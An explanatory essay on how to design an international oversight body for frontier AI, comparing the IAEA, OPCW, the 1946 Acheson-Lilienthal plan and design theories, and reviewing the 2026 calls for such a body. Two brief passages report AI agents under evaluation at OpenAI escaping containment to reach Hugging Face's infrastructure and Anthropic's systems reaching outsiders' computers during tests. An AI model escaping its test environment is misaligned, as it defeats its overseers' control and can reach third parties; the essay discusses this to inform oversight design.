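# Designing an international oversight body that has no close precedent

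## What an international oversight body does and why AI has no ready model

An international oversight body sets rules for an activity in many countries, checks whether the parties follow them, or does both. Governments have created such bodies for nuclear materials, chemical weapons, nuclear tests and civil aviation. None exists for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of more than thirty countries asked UN members to consider founding one, and about 400 scientists asked for one outright. Its designers would have to decide what it may examine, whom it employs and what happens when it finds a breach.

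### The jobs, and who does them

Five bodies come up often in the debate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) went into Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War to find its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and oversee their destruction. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has overseen the destruction of chemical weapons and inspected the chemical industry since 1997. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear explosions, although its treaty has never entered into force. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes the common technical and safety rules for international flight.

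ICAO mainly sets standards. Its rules fill 19 technical annexes to a convention that governments signed in Chicago in 1944. National regulators implement and enforce those rules, as the [Re]Group Playbook, a newsletter of the United Nations Foundation, explains.

The arms control bodies also do verification, which means gathering evidence and judging from it whether a party keeps its commitments. This usually begins with a declaration, a party's own statement of its relevant sites, materials or activities. Inspectors can then start from a list and look for false entries instead of searching a whole country. Under IAEA safeguards, a state reports how much nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors count and weigh items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. Then they compare their findings with the state's records.

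Inspectors rarely check everything. Suppose a state declares 100 containers but has emptied 10 of them. Inspectors who open 20 at random will find at least one empty container about 90% of the time. If the state has emptied only one, the chance drops to 20%. For N declared items, of which r are false and n get checked, the chance of detection is roughly 1 − (1 − n/N)^r. So the IAEA has to decide beforehand how much missing material would matter. For plutonium its figure is 8 kilograms, about what a first bomb might take, and it uses that figure to work out how many items to check.

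Sampling at declared sites cannot reveal a site that the state left off its declaration, so it is much harder to check that a declaration is complete than that it is correct. To look for undeclared sites, states use national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. The chemical weapons treaty adds the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site at the request of one party that suspects another. Because such a visit could expose secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the treaty also provides for managed access, an inspection under agreed limits.

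Judging the evidence is a separate job, and inspectors often do not make the final decision. At the IAEA, a board of 35 member states decides whether to find a country in breach. The CTBTO leaves the judgment entirely to governments, sending them its data and analysis so they can decide whether a tremor was caused by a bomb.

Punishment mostly lies outside the body altogether. The IAEA's board can report a breach to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006, and the Council may then impose sanctions or may not. People who call for a body "with teeth" are therefore often asking for something that the best-known bodies lack. The same gap is already visible in AI. Technical standards can fix how an AI agent (a system that acts on its own through software tools) identifies itself and what records it must leave. They cannot settle who has to comply, who inspects or what the penalty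 is, as Biometric Update points out in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

### Two ways to design a body

Designers can derive an oversight body's powers and structure from the problem and the facts of the technology (design from principles), or take them from an earlier body they judge similar in relevant ways (design by analogy). The difference is clearest when deciding whether the body should employ its own inspectors or borrow them from states.

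International oversight bodies have staffed their inspections in different ways, so a designer who works by analogy has to choose which one to follow. The IAEA and the OPCW employ their inspectors as international civil servants, who may not take instructions from any government. UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments, which got specialists to Iraq quickly but later led to accusations that some of them were serving their own intelligence agencies. To justify choosing one model, the designer has to argue that frontier AI is more like one case than the other in some respect that matters for staffing, and that requires reasoning from principles.

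A designer working from principles would start with the inspectors, who need to understand how companies currently train AI systems. Few people outside those companies do, and the knowledge goes out of date quickly, so lifelong inspectors would fall behind. Borrowing experts would keep the body's knowledge current, but inspectors will see information valuable to a company's rivals, and experts on loan would eventually return to employers who would like to have it. The body could get some of the benefits of both loans and permanent staff by employing inspectors for only a few years and restricting where they may work next. The OPCW already limits most of its staff to seven years, so the case for fixed terms does not rest on argument alone.

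### What "no close precedent" means

Many parts of the work have precedents. Seals, sampling, staff rules and managed access do not depend on whether the object is plutonium or software. The claim that AI has no ready model means that no earlier body is similar enough to copy whole, which might be true for three separate reasons.

AI may be a new kind of object to oversee, because it is software that people can copy, modify and send across borders. The [Re]Group Playbook concludes that this makes nuclear-style verification nearly impossible. That goes too far, because the data centres that train the largest systems are large and hard to copy. Setting a threshold is a real difficulty, though. The IAEA uses a figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium, but nobody has agreed on the corresponding figure for an AI system, or on whether it should count computing power, test results or something else.

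An AI oversight body may also differ in whom it oversees. OPCW inspectors visit private chemical plants, but the treaty binds the state, and the state answers for its firms. In frontier AI, a handful of companies own the systems and know most about them, and much of the danger so far has arisen inside those companies before any product reached a customer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its own systems had reached outsiders' computers during tests. Inspecting only finished products would come too late in cases like these.

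Treaties may also be too slow for AI. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons began in 2014, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalled in an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg, and governments still have no binding treaty on them. A study group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms standards, increased its work items on AI agents from eight to 25 in one year. A treaty that set out technical rules in 2026 could be obsolete before enough states had ratified it.

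### The calls of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) alongside the UN General Assembly in New York. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to "explore creating" an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

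In their call for global oversight of frontier AI models, world leaders proposed an institution that would enable verification but would not necessarily carry out inspections itself. The text doesn't specify who would judge or punish a breach. It also doesn't establish an agency, set thresholds or make any test compulsory, as the Hindustan Times observed in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). According to Anews, Støre himself compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, so the design drew on analogy from the first day.

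Counts of the signatories differ. The first-day list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The [Re]Group Playbook later put the number of countries at more than 30. The absences matter more than the exact count, because the United States and China, home to the companies that build most frontier systems, had not signed as of 22 September. Neither had Britain, France, Japan or India.

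The signatories also insist that oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI, which addresses an old suspicion among some developing countries. Dwan, who worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, told Goldberg that these countries asked at the time whether safety was a pretext for keeping the technology from them. She now sees more agreement that safety needs to be discussed.

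Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on, and that the EU and the US could act now under existing European AI law and laws against hacking, as cash.ch reported in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is probably right that negotiations would take years, but this is a weaker argument against starting them. Governments can enforce present law while drafting a treaty, and European law would not by itself let anyone inspect a data centre in China.

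Other leaders brought other plans to the same Assembly:

- UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a "multilateral AI risk management framework, supported by credible and independent oversight", as quoted in the Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). He also welcomed the Norwegian-Finnish call.
- Britain proposed global principles, and Türkiye a UN convention.
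- Germany and Singapore asked for mandatory testing and incident reporting, and Austria for an instrument on autonomous weapons.
- Singapore also proposed a framework convention, the kind of treaty that fixes general duties first and leaves the details to later agreements.

Singapore's plan is the most useful of these to a designer because its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, separated the jobs an oversight body would do. He pointed to the ITU for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification. Because countries do not trust one another, he would start more modestly, with scientific cooperation on comparable tests and cross-border incident reports. Biometric Update notes that his plan leaves open whether one country would accept another's evaluation of a model and whether an international body would have any enforcement powers of its own.

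In a letter on 13 October, around 400 researchers from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a body with a narrower remit, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, relaying Reuters, 2026). It would set containment standards, which are rules for keeping a system under test from reaching the outside world, and keep a registry of significant security incidents, to be made public eventually. The signatories want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from external networks at first, under independent oversight. They do not think voluntary commitments are enough. Six US companies had signed an unenforceable White House accord a month earlier.

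This institution is smaller than the one Støre and Stubb have in mind. It is also easier to specify, because an inspector can establish whether a test machine has a network connection, while governments have not yet agreed on how to measure whether a model has crossed a "capability threshold". But containment standards only cover escapes during testing, not a model that its owner releases on purpose.

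### What has followed

The quickest result came outside the UN, on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies in Paris, where they signed a "Paris Call" on AI safety. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the terms: a common framework for evaluating models, a public repository of non-sensitive results, early warning of serious incidents, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Developers also promised to build in ways of shutting their systems down. The signatories did not agree to create a new institution, only to study a mechanism for international cooperation.

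BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the declaration. The US and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. The commitments are not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the contents, but in Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* he said that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". Still, companies signed alongside governments and promised outside experts access to their models. An oversight body would have to obtain a similar promise from companies and enforce it.

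Progress at the UN has consisted of creating forums. In 2025 the General Assembly created both a scientific panel of 40 experts, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others confer. Even these met resistance. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (United Nations) reports that the United States called the panel a "significant overreach" and forced a vote on its members, which it lost by 117 to 2. In September 2026 President Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026). The next day the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House science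 adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026).

Supporters are still campaigning for Singapore's convention. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration that backs it and urges the General Assembly to pass a resolution opening negotiations. The Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, but informal plenaries do not adopt resolutions. Biometric Update describes the meeting's aim as building political support for the second Global Dialogue.

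The UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair that Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their predecessors, after the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, reported that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The new co-chairs have to lead governments to "common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), but their task does not include founding an oversight body. The Dialogue's result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

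## Deriving a design from stated principles

A designer derives an oversight body from principles by stating the harm it should prevent, identifying which activity must be controlled to prevent that harm, and working out what evidence would show a breach. The body's powers, membership and decision rules should then follow from these conclusions.

Suppose the harm to prevent is a government secretly training an AI system beyond an agreed limit. The activity to control is the large training run, and evidence of a breach would come from the number of chips, their electricity use and their logs. Inspectors would therefore need to enter data centres and read the logs. Every state with enough chips for such a run would have to belong, and somebody would have to rule on ambiguous evidence before the run finished.

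Now suppose the harm is that a company publishes a dangerous system for anyone to download. Nobody needs an inspector to discover this, and nobody can recall the system once people have copied it. A body meant to prevent this would have to test systems before release and have the power to refuse permission, and its staff might never visit a data centre. The leaders who signed the call of September 2026 did not choose between harms like these, which is partly why their proposed institution's powers are so vague.

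### From the problem to the body's features

Nothing about chips or logs tells a designer how many states should have a vote. In 2001 Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, offered a framework that helps with this step. They assume that states design institutions deliberately, to serve their own goals, so differences in design reflect differences in the problems states face. They describe a design by five features:

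- membership: who belongs
- scope: which issues the institution covers
- centralisation: whether a single body does important jobs such as collecting information or settling disputes
- control: how members take decisions, above all by voting
- flexibility: how the rules adapt to new circumstances

Sixteen conjectures link these features to the problems. The table groups the conjectures by problem and adds where each problem arises in frontier AI.

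| Problem | Design the conjectures predict | Where it arises in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement: parties gain by cheating | Fewer members, wider scope, more centralisation | A state or company could take the lead by secretly breaking a limit |
| Distribution: parties prefer different agreements | More members, wider scope, more flexibility | Countries without frontier companies want access to the technology |
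| Uncertainty about behaviour | More centralisation | Outsiders cannot see what a data centre is computing |
| Uncertainty about the state of the world, meaning the consequences of actions | More centralisation, more power for members to block decisions, more flexibility | Nobody knows what the next systems will be able to do |
| Uncertainty about preferences | Fewer members | A rival may want safety, or may want to win |
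| Many parties, or very unequal ones | Wider scope, more centralisation, less control for each member, less flexibility; more say for the largest contributors | AI affects nearly every country, but a few host most of the chips and companies |

Koremenos and colleagues measure an enforcement problem by how much the parties must value the future for cooperation to hold. In an invented example, each side earns 3 a year while both keep an agreement, 5 in any year when it cheats undetected, and 1 a year once the agreement has collapsed. If cheating is discovered after k years and ends the agreement for good, each side does at least as well by complying if δ^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), where δ is what a benefit of 1 next year is worth today. δ must be at least 0.5 if discovery takes one year and about 0.87 if it takes five, so with the longer delay only very patient parties would comply.

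Faster detection lets less patient parties cooperate, which is the basic case for inspectors. But inspection is not always enough. If cheating yielded 20 a year instead of 5, δ would have to be about 0.89 even with discovery after one year. If a secret lead in AI let the cheater ignore any later punishment, no amount of patience would sustain cooperation, and inspectors would have to catch the breach before it produced that lead.

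### Where the conjectures conflict

Frontier AI has every problem in the table at once, and some of the conjectures imply conflicting designs, most clearly on membership. Enforcement problems favour a small group, because free riding gets worse as numbers grow and punishing one cheat can interrupt cooperation among everyone else. But a larger group helps with disputes over distribution, since more trades are possible and each state worries less that a particular rival is gaining more than it is.

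Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suggest using different features for different problems, such as restricting membership to help with enforcement and widening the scope to help with distribution. In AI, the few states that host frontier development could accept strict inspection, while a wider agreement could give other states access to AI services and help with testing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, offering peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons.

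Flexibility raises a similar difficulty. Nobody can foresee what AI systems will do in five years, so the rules need to be easy to change, but large groups change rules slowly. Commodity agreements among forty or so countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G7. One solution is to let a smaller body adjust the technical rules without a new treaty.

Voting rules are harder to settle. States want a veto when they are unsure what an institution will lead to, and the United States and China could both demand one because the body would be useless without them. But a body in which many members can block decisions may never find anyone in breach.

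Eight studies, on subjects from airline fares to prisoners of war, accompanied the framework. In the concluding article of *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) report that nearly 70 per cent of the findings strongly supported the conjectures and about 11 per cent strongly contradicted them. These percentages alone are a weak guide to how much weight a designer should give the conjectures, because the contributors chose which ones to address and two of the studies are mainly mathematical models. The pattern of findings is more useful. All three studies that addressed the link between enforcement problems and small membership went against it. River pollution shows why: if German factories poison a river and the Dutch suffer downstream, an institution without Germany is pointless.

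The same goes for AI. A club of well-behaved states without the United States or China would be easy to run but would miss most frontier AI development. So the conflict over membership is less evenly balanced than it looks in the table. A designer should probably start with the states that have the chips and then work out how to get them to follow the rules. The advice on uncertainty has better support, with 13 of 14 tests in its favour. In particular, all five studies that tested whether uncertainty about the state of the world leads to more flexible rules found that it does.

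Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of 'Rational Design'*, criticises the framework for hardly discussing interests or power, even though disputes over distribution appear in six of the eight studies and powerful states tend to win such disputes. He also finds "centralisation" too broad. The term covers which jobs a central body does, but not whether they are done by all members together, a few members or an independent staff. It also doesn't separate the authority to do a job from the ability to do it. That distinction matters for AI because a treaty could give a body the legal right to test frontier models years before it had anyone able to do so.

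### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

In 1946 a group of American advisers had to design an oversight body for atomic energy with no earlier atomic agency to copy. On 7 January the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which gave the detailed work to a board of five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, led the board, which also included one physicist, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and three business executives. By 16 March the board had finished the Acheson-Lilienthal report, published as Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*.

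*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* starts from a commitment that the United States had already made, so the consultants did not have to decide whether international control was a good idea. Their argument then follows much the order described above, moving from the reasons for control and the early idea of achieving it by inspection to the features of a workable plan, then to an organisation with those features, and finally to the transition.

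*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* first found that the problem had limits, because only uranium could start the production of explosive material on a useful scale. Protection would be "vastly more difficult", it said, if bombs could be made from clay or iron. Because uranium was indispensable, an authority that controlled it could control every later stage of production.

The board expected the obvious design to fail. Under it, nations would sign a treaty promising not to build bombs, run their own atomic industries and admit inspectors. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to spot small diversions from a lawful process or prove what a government intended. Rival governments that each owned such plants would keep suspecting each other whatever the inspectors reported. The board also doubted that an agency that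 only policed other people's work could attract scientists good enough to keep up with it.

So the board proposed taking the dangerous activities away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or control the uranium and thorium mines, run the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium, and do the research on explosives. Nations and companies could do the safer work under licence. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its soil.

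International ownership made the inspectors' job much easier. If no nation may lawfully run an enrichment plant, finding one proves a breach, whatever its owner meant to do with it. In today's terms, the board used a legal rule to improve distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a prohibited use of a technology from a permitted one. The authority's engineers would also know what to look for, because they would be running such plants themselves. The AI equivalent would be to let only an international laboratory train systems above some threshold, so that any other training run of that size would be a breach. A handful of companies would then lose the most valuable part of their business.

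The line between dangerous and safe work depended partly on "denatured" fuel, which was uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with another isotope of the same element to make it unsuitable for explosives but still usable in a reactor. The board thought nations could run power stations on this fuel with little danger, because removing the added isotope would take complex plants and a great deal of skill.

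Doubts about denaturing arose within days of publication. *State Department response to questions of atomic material* (1946), a press release of 9 April, explains that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called together leading scientists from the project to consider how much safety denaturing gave. They concluded that it helped but was not adequate on its own. Denaturing has held up fairly well for uranium, since fuel diluted to less than 20 per cent uranium-235 is impractical for a bomb, but it failed for plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a nuclear device made with what its government calls reactor-grade plutonium.

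The case for owning mines and enrichment plants did not depend on denaturing, so this error would not have invalidated the whole plan. But many power stations classed as safe would have had to be reclassified as dangerous. The authority would then have had to run much more of the industry or go back to inspecting national plants, an approach the board had judged inadequate.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

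President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch revised the plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority but let it control mines without necessarily owning them. He also added swift and certain punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment.

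Acheson disliked the additions. The original plan relied on warning. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the others would see it and have time to respond. A promise of punishment adds little when the violator is a great power, because carrying it out would probably mean war, with or without a veto.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons, then destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. The veto would stay. At the end of December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of plants that nations would continue to own. The Western majority rejected this, which was consistent with the board's argument.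 A year later the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the majority's work, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

Some people blame Baruch for the failure, since his attack on the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse. Others think that Stalin had decided to build a bomb and would have refused any plan that stopped him. A third explanation is the order of the plan's steps. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* admitted that its plan would remove nearly all of America's advantage, but only over a period of years. During those years the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign experts while the United States still had bombs. The United States tested two of them at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations.

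Baruch's changes are probably not enough to explain the failure. The Soviet Union also objected to foreign ownership of its industry and to the sequence, which were both in the original plan. The other explanations are harder to choose between, because a government determined to have a bomb and one afraid of its rival's bombs would both have refused. In either case, the consultants had neglected a requirement that Koremenos and colleagues set for an institution's rules. The rules must be "incentive compatible", which means that members follow them because doing so serves their interests. The consultants worked out carefully what would make the world safe from atomic weapons but gave much less thought to why Stalin would prefer their plan to a bomb of his own.

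### Is the past any guide?

Rational Design has a similar gap. It explains institutions that states agreed to create, so its cases would not include a plan that failed in negotiation. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias their results.

Wendt (2001), in *Driving with the Rearview Mirror*, made a broader objection. He argued that explaining institutions is about the past, while making them is about the future. A designer therefore needs to know which institutions are effective and which values they should pursue, and the framework supplies neither kind of knowledge.

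Koremenos and colleagues agreed that both were missing but rejected the mirror metaphor. They replied that nobody can test a theory against future choices, so a theory tested on past ones is the best guide available. They conceded that the framework would not help much if designers knew nothing about the future, but said that nothing else would either. Wendt also pointed out that the framework treats uncertainty as known outcomes with known odds. Koremenos and colleagues granted this too, but thought that flexible rules and a central body to gather information would probably help even when nobody could list the outcomes, which is closer to the situation in AI.

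Koremenos and colleagues have the better argument about the use of the past, because a designer who ignored past institutions would still be relying on experience, only less carefully. But their concession about effectiveness matters more than they allow. The conjectures predict what self-interested states will choose, and states sometimes choose weak inspection because they want it. Even a theory that predicted this choice perfectly would not give designers a reason to copy it.

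### Starting from failures

Principles can also mislead, especially if they describe a perfect world. In *Prescribing Institutions Without Ideal Theory*, Wiens rejects the view, held by many political philosophers, that one should first work out what fully just institutions would look like and then design reforms that bring existing ones closer. He compares institutional design to building a house, where an architect decides what the house should be like and an engineer works out whether the roof will stay up. He thinks philosophers have done plenty of the architect's work but too little of the engineer's.

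Wiens's example is a proposal by the philosopher Allen Buchanan that governments should recognise a new state only if it respects human rights at home and abroad, did not take power from a legitimate state, and is at least minimally democratic. Wiens asks why governments would agree to this, though he does not dispute the values behind it. States that abuse rights would draw attention to their own record, and states that respect rights often need oil or other resources from states that abuse them. Buchanan had little reason to consider these pressures, because his method was to judge a reform by how well it fits the ideal.

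Wiens would start from failures instead. The designer finds out what caused a bad outcome that has happened, then looks for an institution that would interrupt those causes. In AI, that might mean starting with the agents that escaped from an OpenAI test in July 2026 and asking how they got out, who could have noticed, and who had both the power and a reason to stop the test. The scientists' letter of October 2026 calls for containment standards and a registry of incidents, which suggests that its signatories asked similar questions.

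This approach suits AI oversight well where there are failures to study. It also addresses whether a design can withstand the pressures on it, a question the consultants of 1946 neglected. But Wiens was writing about injustices that already exist. Many people want an AI oversight body in order to prevent disasters that have not happened, so there is no record of what caused them, and waiting for a disaster to study would defeat the body's purpose.

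### Assuming the worst

A designer can still prepare for failures that have not happened, by assuming that the things that would make them likely are true. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025, used this method. They wanted to know which international agreements on AI states could verify, and they made four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

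- Developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many data centres with little loss of efficiency. Verification therefore has to cover small sites as well as large ones.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of compute produces much more capable systems. A limit set in compute could soon be too generous.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
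- Treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail. Verification therefore has to protect secrets while it proves compliance.

Together, the assumptions about secret work create what the paper calls the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. The paper argues that a verification scheme that works under all four assumptions will probably also work if some of them are wrong.

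Harack and colleagues conclude from these assumptions that states must help to prove their own compliance. Satellites and spies can show broadly how another country is investing in chips and power, but they can't reliably show what the chips are computing. They build their schemes around chips because physical objects are easier to control than information such as data and algorithms. They think states could verify rules for data centres after a few years of serious effort, although detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very difficult to verify.

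This method guards against the mistake the 1946 board made with denatured plutonium, when it relied on an optimistic technical estimate to decide what nations could safely do. But insisting on a design that would work under every pessimistic assumption could produce a body that starts work too late. One of the schemes requires special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that all sides have checked. If training stays concentrated in a few huge sites, states might manage with something simpler and have it sooner.

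Not all the premises are pessimistic. Harack and colleagues expect specialised chips to remain central to AI even if its methods change, so chips play the same role in their argument as uranium did in the board's in 1946. The board was right about uranium, and Harack and colleagues may be right about chips, but their second assumption casts some doubt on this, because algorithms could improve enough to let people build dangerous systems on ordinary computers. They are also partly optimistic about politics, since they assume that governments will want to protect their secrets but base their timetable on those governments making a serious effort to let themselves be checked.

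## Modelling a design on an earlier body

Many proposals for an AI oversight body start from an existing body. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions and 35 examples that authors commonly use as models. The IAEA was the most prominent example for bodies that would enforce rules, so Støre's comparison to it in September 2026 was familiar.

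To model a new body on an earlier one, a designer matches parts of the earlier body to parts of the new problem and copies the features that went with them. A designer who starts from the IAEA might match uranium to advanced chips, enrichment plants to data centres, and 8 kilograms of plutonium to some quantity of compute. Declarations, seals and visiting inspectors then follow almost automatically. The matching needs the most care. Matching uranium to trained models instead would produce an agency that tried to keep count of files, even though anyone with a file can copy it.

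Copying an earlier body's rules saves drafting work. The chemical weapons treaty already has rules on inspectors' visas, equipment and samples, and a new treaty could reuse much of the wording. Copying also saves bargaining, because negotiators can start from a compromise that governments have already accepted. For example, 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and member states elect the other 22 for two years, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). Negotiators on AI could propose the same split and argue only about which states count as advanced.

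Third, modelling a new body on an earlier one makes it easier to establish the new body's legitimacy. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012), a paper on why many governments fail to deliver basic services, describes how an organisation can justify itself by pointing either to its own achievements or to a similar organisation that people believe works elsewhere. A new body has no achievements yet, so its founders have to rely on the comparison.

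### How analogies mislead

When President Johnson's advisers argued in 1965 about sending ground troops to Vietnam, they often compared the situation to Korea, where American troops had driven back an invasion by the communist north. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, who studied these arguments, found that leaders use an analogy to judge what kind of situation they face, how much is at stake and what to do, and to reassure themselves that the action will work and is right. George Ball, a senior State Department official, had written a long memorandum on how the two cases differed. For example, South Vietnam's government was unstable, and the United States had no UN mandate to fight there. The memorandum did not change the decision. Khong's explanation is that people pick an analogy because of an obvious likeness and then give too little weight to facts that don't fit it.

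Designers of institutions usually have more time than a president's advisers, but they can make the same mistake. They may also choose a comparison to support a conclusion they have already reached. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that people who use historical analogies are typically already motivated reasoners. For example, a government that wants light rules for AI has a reason to favour ICAO as a model, whatever the merits of the comparison, because ICAO leaves enforcement to national regulators.

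Designers may also copy what a body looks like without copying what makes it work, which Pritchett and colleagues call "isomorphic mimicry". In the Solomon Islands, an international mission to restore law and order spent millions of dollars on a modern courthouse and jail. The courts used the new building twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Mozambique adopted budget laws and software that put it ahead of every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on a scale devised by aid donors. But its average grade was a B for laws and procedures and only a C for what officials did with them. Officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

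The same paper describes "premature load bearing", which happens when a young organisation has to do work that is still too hard for it. An AI agency that had to decide whether to approve each frontier model in its first year would be in this position. It might approve them all because it could not test them properly and could not admit this.

Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* objects that the measures of government performance used to support the mimicry argument make the record of development look too grim. Public Finance Focus, in *Development* (2012), defends some mimicry by citing the term's origin in biology, where an edible butterfly that looks like an inedible one avoids being eaten. A new oversight body might likewise survive its first budget fights because it resembles the IAEA, but this would help only if its staff used the time to learn the job.

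Pritchett and colleagues think copying works for problems with a universal technical solution, such as vaccines, and fails where the work consists of many decisions that depend on local circumstances. On that basis, an AI body could safely copy the sampling formula for checking declared items, but it would have much more trouble copying a procedure for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

### A test for an analogy

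Two Harvard scholars, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, devised simple exercises for officials in *Thinking in Time* (1986). *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes them. Officials first list what is known, unclear and presumed about the situation. When somebody offers an analogy, they list the similarities and differences between it and the present case. May thought that officials needed to talk more if they could not find at least three of each. NASA's history office recommends much the same steps.

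They also ask "Alexander's question": what new evidence would change a presumption? It is named after Russell Alexander, a public health professor who advised the US government in 1976, when officials feared that a new swine flu would repeat the 1918 pandemic. He asked what information would make his colleagues stockpile the vaccine instead of immediately vaccinating everyone, and they had no good answer. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, and the pandemic never came.

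The weakness of the lists, as Ball's memorandum shows, is that any two cases differ in countless ways, and a list does not show which differences matter. A designer can learn more by identifying the mechanism that made a feature work in the earlier body and checking whether it is present in the new case. An IAEA seal works because nobody can take plutonium out of a container without opening it. A seal on a rack of servers would show that nobody had removed the chips, but not whether anyone had copied a model out over the network. A seal would therefore work for chips but not for models, even though the list of differences between plutonium and servers is the same in both cases.

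The whole test has four steps:

1. List what is known, unclear and presumed about the new case.
2. List at least three likenesses and three differences between the two cases.
3. For each feature to be copied, name the mechanism that made it work.
4. Ask whether that mechanism is present in the new case, and what evidence would change the answer.

### From nuclear to chemical inspection

Negotiators modelled the OPCW on the IAEA, as Wasil and colleagues note, and adopted its practice of visiting declared sites. But the chemical weapons treaty contains one set of inspection rules for all its members, whereas IAEA safeguards rest on a separate agreement with each state. In *Building on the Experience* (2004), Terence Taylor, a former chief inspector in Iraq, considers this a significant advance.

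The IAEA's method of inspecting declared sites largely suited chemical arsenals. An arsenal big enough to matter in a war weighs many tonnes and fills bunkers, so inspectors can count it and watch its destruction. The method was less suited to finding hidden production, because ordinary chemical plants are common and some could make ingredients for weapons. Inspectors had also just discovered in Iraq how much a state could hide from the IAEA by leaving sites off its declaration. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore added challenge inspections, which the IAEA did not have.

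The right to request a challenge inspection looks strong on paper because the accused state cannot refuse the visit. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Delay is a bigger problem, because Taylor estimates that the rules could let a state keep inspectors out for up to seven days.

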